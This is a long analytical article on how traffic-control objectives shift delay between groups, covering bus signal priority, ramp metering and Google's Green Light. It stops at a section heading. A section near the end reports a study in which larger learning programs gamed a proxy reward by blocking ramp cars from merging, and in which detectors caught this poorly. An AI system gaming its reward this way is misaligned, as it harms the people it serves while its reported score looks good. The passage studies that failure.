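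Conditional priority adds almost no delay for other traffic, but it also has a different goal. It is meant to keep buses on schedule, and its results look best by that measure. U.S. DOT's *At an intersection in Eindhoven, the Netherlands a transit signal priority system* summarises measurements at one junction. On the day with conditional priority, buses got an average of 17 seconds closer to their timetable while passing through the junction, compared with 11 seconds further from it on the day without. Leaving out the earliest 15% and the latest 15%, buses ran between 3.3 minutes early and 2.5 minutes late without priority, and between 1.0 minute early and 2.2 minutes late with it.

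Most of that improvement came from fewer buses running early. Priority can't directly explain this, because early buses didn't receive it on either day, so something else may have differed between the two days. The improvement still matters to passengers, because people who reach the stop on time can miss a bus that leaves early.

The same work included a simulation of a simple bus route with 10-minute stretches between stops. With no control, the middle 70% of buses ran from 3.5 minutes early to 3.5 minutes late. Holding early buses at stops until their scheduled departure changed the range to between 0 and 4.1 minutes late. With conditional priority alone, the range was 1.9 minutes early to 1.9 minutes late, and with both measures it was between 0 and 2.0 minutes late. Holding delays passengers already on board for the benefit of those still walking to the stop.

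### Changing the timing underneath, in Boston

Furth and colleagues argue that traffic lights can often be timed to help one group without hurting another, although absolute priority in Eindhoven fits the common belief that one group's gain is another's loss. They attribute disappointing results in the United States partly to the order in which engineers work. In most American cities, they write, one group of specialists times the lights for cars with software that ignores buses. A different group then adds bus priority without the authority to change that timing, so buses get whatever room is left by an objective that did not include them.

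To test this, Furth and colleagues simulated ten junctions at four sites in Boston, using peak-hour traffic and the signal settings of 2017 and 2018. They compared the existing timing, the existing timing with priority added, and a new timing with priority. Each result combines ten runs of an hour and a half.

| Site | Junctions | Bus delay per junction, existing timing (s) | Priority added (s) | New timing and priority (s) | Pedestrian delay under new timing |
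|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Line Way at D Street | 1 | 45 | 32 | 4.5 | Unchanged |
| Tremont Street | 5 | 20 | 15 | 8.6 | Down 45% at two junctions, unchanged at three |
| South Huntington Avenue | 2 | 22 | 12 | 2.5 | Down 62% |
| Washington Street | 2 | 21 | 15 | 8 | Down 52% |

Across the ten junctions, adding priority to the existing timing saved buses 7 seconds per junction, and changing the timing as well saved 16 seconds. Priority alone raised pedestrian delay by about 5% and slightly raised average vehicle delay at two of the four sites. With the new timing, average vehicle delay fell or stayed the same at all four.

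D Street shows how this can happen. The existing lights were timed to give cars on D Street successive greens, and buses had one short green in each 110-second cycle, although 73 buses an hour crossed in the morning peak. Under the new plan, D Street stays green until a bus approaches. The controller then begins the change once D Street has had at least 16 seconds of green, and the bus usually gets its green 11.5 seconds after passing the detector. The lights are no longer coordinated with those at neighbouring junctions, yet average vehicle delay fell slightly.

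At South Huntington Avenue and Washington Street, the lights used to stop all traffic while pedestrians crossed, which made the cycle long. The new plan lets pedestrians cross alongside parallel traffic, and at South Huntington Avenue the cycle drops from 100–134 seconds to 40–68 seconds. Buses, drivers and pedestrians all wait less because the old timing included time that nobody used. Once that unused time is gone, giving buses more help would presumably mean taking green time from other road users.

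Pedestrians at these two sites have lost a crossing phase free of cars and now share it with turning vehicles. Boston's policy limits the average number of right turns across a crossing to 3.5 per cycle, or 5.5 if pedestrians get a head start. Furth and colleagues kept within the limits, but shorter cycles make this easier without reducing the number of cars that turn across the crossing each hour. If 150 cars an hour turn right, a two-minute cycle has 5 turns, which breaks the 3.5 limit, while a one-minute cycle has 2.5, which meets it. Many pedestrians already walked with the parallel traffic instead of waiting for their own phase, so the added exposure to turning cars may be small in practice, but the total time saved does not measure it.

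Some of the gain also came from changes to the street. The plans moved bus stops to the far side of junctions at both sites and added short left-turn lanes on South Huntington Avenue, each of which replaced one or two parking spaces. Vehicle delay is an average for each site, so drivers on one side street could have lost time while drivers on the main road saved more.

Furth and colleagues acknowledge that their four simulated sites may not represent other places. They cite Dutch cities, among others, as examples of flexible signal control that can interrupt traffic for buses with little lasting effect. The Eindhoven trial, in which Furth took part, makes that less certain, because giving every bus a green at a busy junction heavily delayed general traffic.

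### Division Street, Portland

The best test of the Boston argument outside a simulator comes from Portland, although the engineers there changed less of the underlying timing. *Next-Generation Transit Signal Priority with Advanced Arrival Time Prediction* (Cesme, Barrios and colleagues, 2025) covers 11.5 miles of Division Street in Portland and neighbouring Gresham, where articulated buses run every 12 minutes for most of the day.

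A neural network trained on past bus positions predicts when each bus will reach the next three junctions. Signal controllers receive priority requests up to two minutes before a bus arrives, compared with about 10 seconds in a typical American scheme. The network only predicts arrival times, and city engineers wrote the rules that turn a prediction into a green light.

Portland's rules give top priority to pedestrians alongside buses. About half the people who board a bus have to cross the main road to reach the stop, so if a bus is still far enough away, the controller ends the main road's green, gives people an extra chance to cross, and returns to green in time for the bus. When no bus is coming, it can also end the main road's green sooner for someone waiting to cross. Keeping a run of greens for drivers on Division Street is a lower priority than buses and pedestrians.

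Cesme and colleagues ran the street without bus priority for four days in May 2023, then with the controllers' standard green extension and early green for three days, and then with the city's own rules until 2 June. Both forms of priority were absolute. They studied the morning and afternoon peaks.

| Change compared with no priority | Standard priority | City's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bus delay at major junctions (s) | −23 | −29 |
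| Bus delay, average of all junctions (s) | −7 | −9 |
| Driving time along the whole corridor (s) | −5 | −21 |
| Wait to cross Division Street, morning (s) | +0.95 | +0.07 |
| Wait to cross Division Street, afternoon (s) | +0.55 | −6.59 |
| Side-street through greens that left a queue, afternoon (per two hours) | +6.4 | +2.9 |
| Main-road left-turn greens that left a queue, afternoon (per two hours) | +5.6 | +4.1 |

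Under the city's rules, bus delay at major junctions fell from 42 to 13 seconds. Cyclists waited about 2 to 6 seconds less. At three junctions that operated the same way throughout, bus delay changed by less than a second, so lighter traffic is unlikely to explain the gain. Cesme and colleagues could not explain why pedestrians benefited in the afternoon but not in the morning. The comparison may understate the benefit, because seven large junctions kept the extra pedestrian crossing time on days without priority.

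Some drivers did lose time. With standard priority, about a third more afternoon greens ended before the queue had cleared, both for through traffic from side streets and for left turns from the main road. Traffic engineers often call this a split failure. Cesme and colleagues call it "not a failure but rather a feature" when early green causes it, as long as later cycles clear the queue. That is reasonable, because cutting those greens short is how the bus gets through. But whether the same reading counts as a fault or as correct operation depends on the objective.

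Cesme and colleagues also had side-street travel times from five junctions. In the morning, travel times changed by no more than 3 seconds on any approach. In the afternoon, the largest increase was 6 seconds, while two approaches became 16 to 22 seconds faster. They conclude that cross traffic suffered no overall harm.

Small losses are hard to rule out with data like these, and small losses to many people can equal a large gain to a few. Suppose 10 buses an hour pass a junction with 40 people on each, and each person saves the average 9 seconds. That is 3,600 person-seconds an hour. If 600 cars with 1.2 occupants each arrive from the side streets, an extra 5 seconds per person would cancel the gain. At a major junction, where the saving is 29 seconds, people in the same side-street traffic would have to lose 16 seconds each to cancel it, and a change of that size should have shown up. The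 case for a net saving in person delay is therefore much stronger at the major junctions than at the minor ones, where buses had little delay to begin with.

The field results give some support to the claim that buses can gain without comparable losses elsewhere, but there are two reasons to question their independence. TriMet, which operates the buses, helped fund the research, and Furth is an author of all three studies, in Eindhoven, Boston and Division Street.

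### What evaluations measure

Division Street is unusual because it has results for people outside the bus. Furth's lecture slides, *Transit Signal Priority*, list American schemes that save under 3 seconds per junction and others with "No measurement at all". Cesme and colleagues add that many evaluations consider only buses, because they rely on the operator's vehicle-location data. A priority system needs bus locations to work, so this data is already available when it starts running. Evaluators usually have to make a separate effort to collect data on people waiting to cross the road.

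In a typical result from Salem, Oregon, late bus arrivals fell by 20% after the city's transit agency introduced bus priority at 22 junctions, and 69% of bus drivers felt less rushed to make up time (U.S. DOT, *A Transit Signal Priority (TSP) Deployment along Salem, Oregon's Lancaster Drive Corridor*, 2026). These figures are preliminary, come from a trade article, and cover only buses and their drivers.

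On a bus route in Provo, Utah, the measured time saving from signal priority depends on the comparison used. U.S. DOT's *Buses Equipped with V2X Transit Signal Priority Technology Completed Their Routes* (2026) reports that buses with the equipment took 69.8 minutes in the first half of 2023, against 69.7 minutes the year before. Buses without it took 72.1 minutes in 2023, and the headline figure is this 2.3-minute difference. If traffic got worse between the two years, the comparison with unequipped buses is fairer. But the equipped and unequipped buses may not have run similar trips, and neither comparison covers effects on people outside the buses.

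U.S. DOT's *Transit Signal Priority implemented in Chicago* (2016) reports that travel time on a one-mile stretch of Western Avenue fell 15% for southbound express buses in the morning and 4% for northbound ones in the afternoon. It also mentions improvements for general traffic in some directions, but the detailed figures are for buses. Among drivers, those on Western Avenue are the most likely to benefit because they share the bus's green light.

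Figliozzi and Feng did estimate the delay to side streets, but on Powell Boulevard, a different Portland street from the one Cesme and colleagues studied. It has 12 junctions under SCATS, and late buses can request priority at each. Combining bus positions with the controllers' logs for March 2013, they found that only 5% of green extensions came at the right time for a bus that had requested one. Another 64% came after the bus had passed, so side-street traffic waited without any benefit to the bus. Early green worked better, with 40% on time. The average saving per request was just 0.3 seconds from extensions and 0.5 seconds from early green. A data review could find this kind of fault, since the logs show requests and greens that do not match.

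To estimate what each early green cost, they used a formula close to the one behind Webster's uniform delay. If priority lengthens a side street's red from R to R + T seconds, the added delay in each lane, in vehicle-seconds, is

D = qs(2RT + T²) / (2(s − q))

where q is the rate at which vehicles arrive and s the saturation flow. The saving in each main-road lane has the same form with a minus sign in front of T², and with that lane's own values of q and R.

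This example uses an early green of 11 seconds, the average on Powell Boulevard, and a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour. Two side-street lanes, each with 300 cars an hour and a normal red of 80 seconds, lose a total of 188 vehicle-seconds. Four main-road lanes, each with 700 cars an hour and a red of 40 seconds, gain a total of 483 vehicle-seconds. Bus passengers gain about 90 person-seconds per early green, as Figliozzi and Feng estimated. With one person in each car, as they assumed, priority causes a net loss of 98 person-seconds if only bus passengers count as beneficiaries, and a net gain of 385 if main-road drivers count too.

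Their own results split in a similar way. At the junctions west of 52nd Avenue, bus passengers gained slightly less from each early green than side-street drivers lost. When they also counted main-road drivers, the net benefit of early greens was clearly positive at every junction. The net benefit of green extensions was roughly zero.

Including those drivers is fair, because their time savings are real. But the formula for their savings does not depend on a bus being present, so if 11 extra seconds of main-road green save that much vehicle delay, they would do so in any cycle. Most of the apparent benefit is then a reason to change the ordinary signal timing. The side streets may have had the longer green for a good reason, such as giving people time to cross a wide road, but Figliozzi and Feng did not count pedestrians.

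*Evaluating the Operational Impact of Multi-Modal Signal Priority* (Yousif, 2025), a master's thesis, reports person delay directly, using a simulation of 17 junctions along Queen Street in Brampton, Ontario, in the afternoon peak. Bus priority cut eastbound bus travel time by 6%. Bus passengers' delay fell by 12.7 hours in total, but delay rose by 33.9 hours for people in cars and by 5.8 hours for those in trucks. Total delay for eastbound travellers therefore rose by 27 hours, or nearly 2%. An operator looking at bus travel times would call this a success even though it increased person delay, which a city might want to minimise.

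The two measures conflict even for buses in the westbound direction, where travel time fell by 9% but bus passengers' total delay rose by 10 hours. Yousif suggests that signal timing or road constraints in that direction may have offset some of the benefit, but this hardly explains why delay rose when buses got faster, so the smaller differences in the thesis need some caution.

Yousif also tried giving priority to trucks and buses together. Eastbound delay fell by 6.4 hours for people in cars, 3.1 for those in trucks and 9.4 for bus passengers, but westbound delay rose for all three groups. These totals include only people travelling along Queen Street. Yousif attributes the eastbound improvement to frequent priority requests that kept the street's lights green. The extra green time came at least partly from the cross streets. Yousif leaves cross-street delay, pedestrians and cyclists to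 future work.

| Place | Type of evidence | Bus results | Other drivers on the bus's road | Side-street drivers | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven | Field | Delay, punctuality | Within an average for all traffic | Within the same average | No |
| Boston | Simulation | Delay | Within an average for all traffic | Within the same average | Delay |
| Division Street, Portland | Field | Delay, punctuality | Travel time, leftover queues | Travel time, leftover queues | Wait after pressing the button |
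| Powell Boulevard, Portland | Field logs and formula | Time saved | Estimated saving | Estimated delay | No |
| Queen Street, Brampton | Simulation | Travel time, person delay | Travel time, person delay | No | No |
| Western Avenue, Chicago | Field | Travel time, delay, punctuality | Mentioned without figures | No | No |
| Provo | Field | Travel time, punctuality | No | No | No |
| Salem | Field | Late arrivals, drivers' views | No | No | No |

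The evaluations largely measured what the engineers were trying to improve. The two with pedestrian results, Boston and Division Street, are also the two where engineers changed the lights with pedestrians in mind. Yousif tested priority for trucks and was the only one to report truck delay separately. In Salem, the aim was punctual buses, and the evaluation counted late ones. This makes a mistake in the objective hard to detect, because the people it left out are often missing from the results too. Furth and Muller found the extra 40 seconds in Eindhoven because the cameras covered all traffic at the busiest junction, including drivers whom absolute priority was never meant to help.

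## Ramp meters in Minnesota and a simulated merge: faster motorways, longer waits to join

A ramp meter is a traffic light on a motorway slip road that lets waiting cars join one at a time. FHWA, the US federal highway agency, dates the first ramp meters, on Chicago's Eisenhower Expressway, to the 1960s. Like bus priority, ramp meters shift waiting from one group of people to another, here from drivers already on the motorway to drivers trying to join it. In 2000 the Minnesota legislature ordered the state to switch off every meter around Minneapolis and St Paul, the Twin Cities, so there are field measurements for both groups.

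### What a ramp meter minimises

When more vehicles reach a bottleneck than it can carry, a queue forms, speeds drop and fewer vehicles get through. Ramp meters are meant to keep the flow just below the bottleneck's capacity. They also break up the bunches of cars that arrive from nearby traffic lights, which makes merging smoother and safer.

The usual objective is to minimise total travel time, including time on the ramps. Zhang and Levinson (2004), in *Optimal freeway ramp control without origin–destination information*, show that if the number of arriving vehicles is fixed, this is the same as maximising

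Σₜ (T − t) · Qₜ

where Qₜ is the number of vehicles that leave the system in time interval t, and T is the end of the control period. The factor T − t rewards early departures, since a vehicle that leaves one interval sooner saves one interval of travel time. Every vehicle has the same weight, and a minute at the ramp counts the same as a minute on the motorway. The constraints are that traffic on each stretch must stay below capacity, and that a ramp cannot release more cars than are waiting there.

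The most efficient solution is to hold cars back at the ramp just upstream of the bottleneck, and to use ramps further back only if that isn't enough. In Zhang and Levinson's example, 4,000 vehicles an hour approach two ramps, and another 1,000 an hour want to join at each. A tenth of the traffic leaves at an exit between the ramps, and a fifth at an exit after the second. The road beyond can carry 4,000 vehicles an hour, but 4,400 would reach it if everybody joined. The best solution lets all 1,000 vehicles on at the first ramp and only 500 at the second. Holding cars at the first ramp would be wasteful, because one in ten of them would have left before the bottleneck anyway.

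The bottleneck also stays at its limit if the ramps share the burden equally, each holding back 263 vehicles an hour, and the total held back rises only slightly, from 500 to 526. If these flows continue, a driver who reaches the second ramp after ten minutes of metering waits ten minutes under the efficient solution, while drivers at the first ramp don't wait at all. With equal sharing, a driver who reaches either ramp at that moment waits about three and a half minutes.

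Zhang and Levinson conclude that the most efficient metering is also the least equitable, because it delays drivers at as few ramps as possible for the benefit of everyone else. They simulated an afternoon peak on 20 km of Highway 169 in the Twin Cities. Without meters, total travel time was 6,929 vehicle-hours. Minnesota's method at the time, which spread the metering over more ramps, cut this to 6,412, and the efficient method cut it to 6,240. The efficient method also caused less total ramp delay, 401 vehicle-hours compared with 661 under Minnesota's method. An agency that monitors only these totals would therefore not notice that the delay was distributed very unevenly.

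### Eight weeks without meters

By the late 1990s, some Twin Cities drivers were waiting more than 20 minutes to join the motorway. In streets.mn's *Metering Motoring* (2014), the transport researcher David Levinson recounts that engineers at the Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) knew about the waits but did not consider ramp delay an important measure. They reasoned that if the motorway carried more vehicles at higher speeds with meters than without, total delay had to be lower. The chief ramp meter engineer told a newspaper that drivers with no faster route were people to "encourage to change jobs or change houses". A state senator campaigned to turn the meters off, and the legislature insisted on a trial, which the engineers expected to be catastrophic.

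The official evaluation, Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001), compared traffic with about 430 meters running as usual, from 11 September to 15 October 2000, and with them flashing yellow, from 16 October to 8 December. The team allowed a week for drivers to adjust and collected data for five weeks under each condition. It focused on four motorway corridors and some main roads parallel to them, and surveyed 1,500 travellers by telephone.

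With the meters off, motorway speeds fell by about 7 miles an hour over the peak period and by 18 in the busiest hour. A nine-mile drive that had taken about 12 minutes took 2.5 minutes longer. Motorway throughput, measured in vehicle-miles, fell by 14% at the busiest times. But the wait at metered ramps, which had averaged 2.3 minutes, almost disappeared.

Crashes at peak times on the metered motorways rose from 261 to 476. Much of the increase was due to the time of year, since the second period, when the meters were off, had shorter days and worse weather. Based on earlier years, Cambridge Systematics expected 377 crashes, so the actual number was 26% higher. This correction assumes a typical autumn, and an unusually bad one would make metering look safer than it is. But eight earlier evaluations elsewhere found that metering reduced crashes by an average of 32%, so the result is not unusual.

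Traffic volume on the motorways fell by 9%, with no significant increase on the parallel roads in the study. Cambridge Systematics thinks drivers probably travelled earlier or later, or used local streets that the team was not observing. The study therefore did not count any effects on people living on those streets.

The team then scaled the results up to the whole region and put a price on them, in dollars of the year 2000.

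| Effect of metering over a year | Amount | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary travel time | 25,121 hours saved | 0.2 |
| Unexpected delay | 2,583,620 hours avoided | 25.4 |
| Crashes | 1,041 avoided | 18.2 |
| Emissions | 1,161 tons avoided | 4.1 |
| Fuel | 5.5 million gallons more used | −8.0 |
| Total | | 40.0 |

The entire traffic management system cost about $7.9 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of $32 million. Counting only the $2.6 million cost of metering raises the net benefit to $37 million.

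Ordinary travel time makes up less than 1% of the total, although the usual objective is to minimise it. Drivers saved a lot of time on the motorway but lost nearly all of it waiting at the ramps. The official case for metering therefore rests on reliability and safety. Without those two rows, metering would show an annual loss of $3.6 million before any equipment costs. Without the reliability row alone, the remaining benefits of $14.6 million still exceed the cost of the whole system, so the case for metering does not depend on how one values reliability.

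The ratio of a hundred hours of unexpected delay to one of ordinary travel time is somewhat suspect, though. On the test corridors, metering made motorway times more predictable by 1.9 minutes per vehicle but ramp times less predictable by 1.85, a net gain of only 0.05 minutes. The net gain in ordinary travel time was larger, at 0.2 minutes, because vehicles saved 2.5 minutes on the motorway and waited 2.3 at the ramp. The huge gap between the two annual totals must therefore come largely from how the team weighted trips and extended the results to other corridors. *Travel Time Variability After A Shock*, which examines several motorways in the afternoon peak during the same shutdown, puts the benefit from less variable travel times at about 37% of the benefit from shorter average times. The two estimates are hard to reconcile for the region as a whole, and part of the difference may come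 from whether the average includes the wait at the ramp.

Cambridge Systematics also considers its estimate of ordinary travel time conservative, because many trips were longer than nine miles and only 54% of peak travellers in the test corridors regularly met a working meter. The others gained speed on the motorway without waiting to join it. Some of them used bypass lanes for shared cars, and others lived beyond the metered area.

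### Short trips pay for long ones

A driver waits at the ramp once, but saves time on every mile afterwards. On the official averages, the saving is 17 seconds a mile, so a driver who waits 2.3 minutes breaks even after a little over eight miles. A driver who waits 20 minutes would break even after 72 miles, further than almost anyone commutes within a city.

Levinson and Zhang (2004), in *Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters*, found the same pattern in data from the shutdown. On Highway 169, metering made trips of three exits or fewer slower and longer trips faster. Exits on the stretch they simulated are on average less than a kilometre apart, so most drivers there made up their ramp wait over a much shorter distance than the regional averages suggest. That distance varies from road to road. Their later analysis of several motorways, *Ramp Meters on Trial* (2006), concluded that metering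 generally helps traffic on the motorway itself but may not shorten whole trips once the ramp wait is included.

Measures of delay leave out some of the burden of ramp meters. *Estimation of Demand Response to Ramp Metering* (Zhang and Levinson, 2002) used traffic counts to estimate how people changed their plans. Meters led people to put off short trips for shopping and other non-work purposes until the meters were off. Without metering, people put off long non-work trips instead. Total travel time doesn't include the inconvenience to someone who stays at home until seven in the evening to avoid a ramp queue.

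Trip length also depends on where people live. People far from the centre make long trips, and some join the motorway before the first meter. In the telephone surveys, those with the longest trips from furthest out were the most likely to find traffic worse during the shutdown and the least likely to want the shutdown to continue. People who live close to the centre make shorter trips and join where the motorway is already full. In response, Detroit metered ramps near the city centre only in the off-peak direction, according to Cambridge Systematics.

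One message in *Correspondence of Ted Volk* disputes that this is unfair. It argues that metering aims to maximise total welfare rather than that of individuals, and that letting drivers from Edina join uncontrolled would lengthen the trips of people in Richfield and other suburbs. This is reasonable, because a driver who joins a full motorway delays everybody behind and, without a meter, bears none of the delay they cause. The argument supports making people who join at the bottleneck wait a bit, but it doesn't establish that a minute of their time should count exactly as much after a 20-minute wait as after none.

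### Counting a long wait for more

Levinson, Zhang and Sheikh (2004), in *Measuring the Equity and Efficiency of Ramp Meters*, a report that MnDOT funded, proposed a different objective, which Zhang and Levinson (2005), in *Balancing Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Meters*, developed further. Instead of total travel time, the controller minimises total weighted travel time, with a higher weight on long ramp waits. A simple way to write an objective of this type, as an illustration and not in their notation, is

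J = Σᵢ (Fᵢ + φ(Rᵢ))

where Fᵢ is the time driver i spends on the motorway, Rᵢ is the wait at the ramp, and φ turns that wait into an equivalent number of motorway minutes. If φ(R) = R, this is the usual objective. Suppose instead that φ(R) = R + R²/10, with R in minutes. One driver who waits 20 minutes then counts as 60, while ten drivers who wait 2 minutes each count as 24 in total. The usual objective gives both cases a total of 20 and has no preference between them.

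Zhang and Levinson show that, under certain assumptions, minimising weighted travel time is equivalent to minimising ramp delay with a non-linear weight. In the simple case where every plan under consideration keeps the motorway flowing freely, motorway times are the same under each plan, so only the ramp term is left to minimise.

The weights can come from evidence about how drivers experience waiting. In *Illusion of Motion*, Zhang, Xie and Levinson (2007) found that people tolerate ramp waits of less than five minutes fairly well, but perceive long ones as up to twelve times as burdensome as time in motion. Even a small extra weight on waiting would matter in the Twin Cities, where a driver on one of the nine-mile test corridors saved 2.5 minutes of driving but waited 2.3 minutes at the ramp. If a minute at the ramp is more than about 9% worse than a minute of driving, the average metered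 driver on such a trip was worse off, leaving aside reliability and crashes.

A weight based on annoyance still does not account for how far people are going. The formula counts a three-minute wait the same for a driver who leaves at the next exit as for one who crosses the whole region at higher speed. It protects people from very long waits, but it does not ensure that those who wait are also those who benefit.

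### The four-minute limit

Minnesota chose a limit instead. When the meters came back in December 2000, they ran at their fastest rate. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) reports on the interim arrangement, in which some meters stayed off and the others worked only four hours a day. Support for a complete shutdown fell from 21% of commuters in 2000 to about 14% in 2001, which the evaluators attributed to the shorter waits. But traffic flow and safety did not recover to their levels before the shutdown. Drivers on the motorway gave up some speed and safety so that others could wait less at the ramp.

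A new control system followed in 2002. According to MnDOT's *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study*, it monitors waits automatically and limits them to four minutes on local ramps and two minutes on ramps between motorways. It also has to keep queues from backing up onto neighbouring roads. MnDOT (2009) said Minnesota law set the four-minute maximum, but the department's current page, *Ramp meters*, lists both limits as aims for its 433 meters.

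The limits override the objective in ways that drivers notice. According to the same page, when the queue on a ramp becomes too long, the meter sometimes releases cars quickly onto a motorway that is already at a standstill. MnDOT does not meter some ramps with very heavy traffic, because it could not do so effectively within the limit. These ramps are probably among the places where metering would help the motorway most.

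The four-minute limit is easier to state and check than a weighting function, and it would have ruled out the waits that caused the political trouble. But on the official averages, a driver who waits the full four minutes needs a trip of more than 14 miles to make up the time, so many short trips would still take longer.

### Sharing the wait around Amsterdam

Riehl, Alami Badissi and colleagues (2026), in *C-EQ-ALINEA*, return to the idea of spreading the wait over more ramps. They start from ALINEA, a widely used controller that looks only at the motorway next to its own ramp. A detector there measures occupancy, the share of time that a vehicle is above it. If occupancy is below a target, the meter releases more cars in the next cycle, and if it is above the target, fewer. Their version adds a second correction:

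qₙ[k] = qₙ[k−1] + K(ô − oₙ[k]) + K_c(Σⱼ wⱼqⱼ[k] − qₙ[k])

Here qₙ[k] is the rate at which ramp n releases cars in cycle k, oₙ is the measured occupancy, ô is the target occupancy, and K and K_c set how strongly the controller reacts. The last bracket compares the ramp with an average of its neighbours that gives closer ramps more weight. A ramp that releases fewer cars than its neighbours therefore speeds up, and its neighbours slow down.

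Riehl and colleagues tested the controllers in a simulation of the A10, the 32 km ring road around Amsterdam, which has 20 on-ramps. They ran each controller ten times and evaluated the period from 10:00 to 18:00. In the table, METALINE is an older controller that coordinates ramps centrally. The two right-hand columns show versions of the new controller that compare each ramp with one or three ramps in either direction.

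| | No control | ALINEA | METALINE | New, one neighbour | New, three neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay across ramps (s) | 283 | 179 | 186 | 157 | 125 |
| Gini coefficient across ramps | 0.264 | 0.235 | 0.222 | 0.199 | 0.189 |
| Average delay at the worst ramp (s) | 550 | 330 | 325 | 272 | 259 |
| Vehicles that departed | 44,994 | 44,812 | 43,555 | 43,749 | 40,798 |

The three-neighbour version has the best results in the first three rows, and Riehl and colleagues recommend it. About 4,200 fewer vehicles departed than without control, a drop of 9%, although they describe throughput as preserved. A motorway with fewer cars on it has less delay. The missing vehicles may have been stuck in queues too long for the simulated ramps, in which case the results leave out their waiting time. If each of them waited just over 11 minutes, counting that time would eliminate the saving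 in total delay compared with ALINEA. Riehl and colleagues acknowledge that the controller does not account for how many cars a ramp can hold.

The one-neighbour version gives better evidence. It let slightly more vehicles depart than METALINE did, and still had lower average delay, a lower Gini coefficient and a shorter delay at the worst ramp. So coordination between neighbouring ramps can probably make metering fairer without making it less efficient, at least compared with METALINE.

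Another one-neighbour version, which scaled the distances between ramps differently, had a Gini coefficient of 0.289, higher than with no control. The Gini coefficient here compares ramps, not people. The added term evens out release rates, so a busy ramp can still have a much longer queue than a quiet one next to it. Riehl and colleagues also compared delay per kilometre across trips of different lengths, and found it was most even under METALINE, followed by the three-neighbour version.

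### A program that closed the ramp

Engineers designed all of these controllers to hold cars back. A program can also learn to do this by itself if blocking the ramp increases its reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) showed this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study of what happens when a learning program becomes more capable while its reward is slightly wrong.

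In a simulation by Pan and colleagues, cars from a ramp merge onto a motorway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, but a neural network controls the acceleration of a few automated ones. The network observes the position and speed of the automated cars and of the vehicles directly ahead of and behind them. The aim, which Pan and colleagues call the true reward, was short commutes with little acceleration, but they trained the network on a proxy that replaced commute time with average speed.

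Small networks learned to merge the automated cars, which slowed the motorway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp and never let them merge. Motorway traffic no longer slowed down, so average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer. Beyond a certain network size, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped, an abrupt change that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. These networks were tiny by current standards. The one they chose as a trustworthy example for this task had a single hidden layer of four units.

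Average speed and average commute time can both go up. In a made-up example, nineteen cars are on a 1,500-metre stretch of motorway, and one car is on the ramp with the same distance to go.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops for 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 19 motorway cars (m/s) | 25 | 30 |
| Speed of the ramp car (m/s) | 15 | 0 |
| Average speed while all 20 are on the road (m/s) | 24.5 | 28.5 |
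| Travel time of each motorway car (s) | 60 | 50 |
| Travel time of the ramp car (s) | 100 | at least 600 |
| Average travel time (s) | 62 | at least 77.5 |

A stationary car lowers the average speed by the same amount whether it has waited ten seconds or ten minutes, because speed cannot fall below zero, but its travel time keeps growing. Using average speed as the objective therefore limits the penalty for one person's wait, and with nineteen others going faster, letting the car go never improves the program's score.

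Pan and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a proxy can go wrong:

- Misweighting means that the proxy includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. A reward that counts both commute time and acceleration, but penalises acceleration too lightly, allows too much carbon pollution.
- An ontological error means that the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commute time as a measure of congestion.
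- A scope error means that the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. If a city monitors speeds only on its motorways, a controller can improve the figures by pushing congestion onto local streets.

They tested four traffic proxies, some at the merge and some at a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one.

| Proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
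|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration penalised too lightly | Misweighting | No | No |
| Lane changes penalised too lightly | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Speed monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows show the same kind of error with opposite results, so the classification helps designers look for mistakes but does not predict which ones will do harm. The study also covered a simulated epidemic, blood sugar control and a video game. Five of the study's nine proxies led to a lower true reward.

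Checking in advance whether a proxy tracks the real aim would have caught the average-speed reward, the only case in which the two were negatively correlated. In most of the others, they rose and fell together across ordinary runs, but larger networks still raised the proxy at the expense of the real aim. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad behaviour automatically by comparing a network's actions with those of a trusted one. For the average-speed merge, two of their three detectors scored 53% and 55%, where guessing would score 50%, and the third scored 71%.

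Scope errors are still common in traffic research. If the city's aim includes pedestrians, nearly all the papers on trained traffic lights in the 2026 review by Zhang, Nassir and colleagues have one.

### Where Minnesota resembles the simulation

According to Levinson, the MnDOT engineers judged the meters by flow and speed on the motorway. In Pan and colleagues' terms, that is a proxy with a scope error, since it omits the ramps. Both the engineers and the simulated program could improve their figures by moving delay to where it was not counted, and in both cases the people who waited longer were few compared with those who gained.

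Flow and speed together are a much better proxy than speed alone. Closing every ramp would keep a motorway fast, but it would carry few vehicles, whereas metering in the Twin Cities raised throughput. When Cambridge Systematics counted the ramp waits, total travel time was still slightly lower with meters than without. In the simulation, by contrast, counting the stopped cars made the average commute significantly longer.

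Holding cars at a ramp is not in itself a sign of a faulty reward either; the program's mistake was never letting the car go. In the example with twenty cars, the nineteen on the motorway save ten seconds each if the ramp car stays back. If the objective is the least total travel time, that saving justifies up to 190 extra seconds at the ramp, which is over three minutes and not far from Minnesota's limit.

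The two cases differ most clearly in what the designers knew and wanted. Pan and colleagues could call one reward the true one because they had written it themselves, and blocking the ramp was a failure by that standard. The engineers in Minnesota knew that some drivers waited 20 minutes, and they thought the result was worth the delay. Their meters worked as intended, so a detector for unintended behaviour would have found nothing wrong. The drivers at the ramps disagreed with the intention, and they got a four-minute limit by going to the legislature.

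## Google's Green Light: fewer stops for cars

Public agencies own and run the ramp meters in Minnesota and the traffic lights in Eindhoven and Portland. Google's Green Light only advises cities on how to retime their lights, based on the movements of phones running Google Maps. Marini (2024), in *How Google uses AI to reduce stop-and-go traffic on your route*, traces the project to a Google team that was looking for ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions in 2020, and dates the first pilot to 2021. The project uses fewer stops as a proxy for lower emissions.

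### From phone traces to new timings

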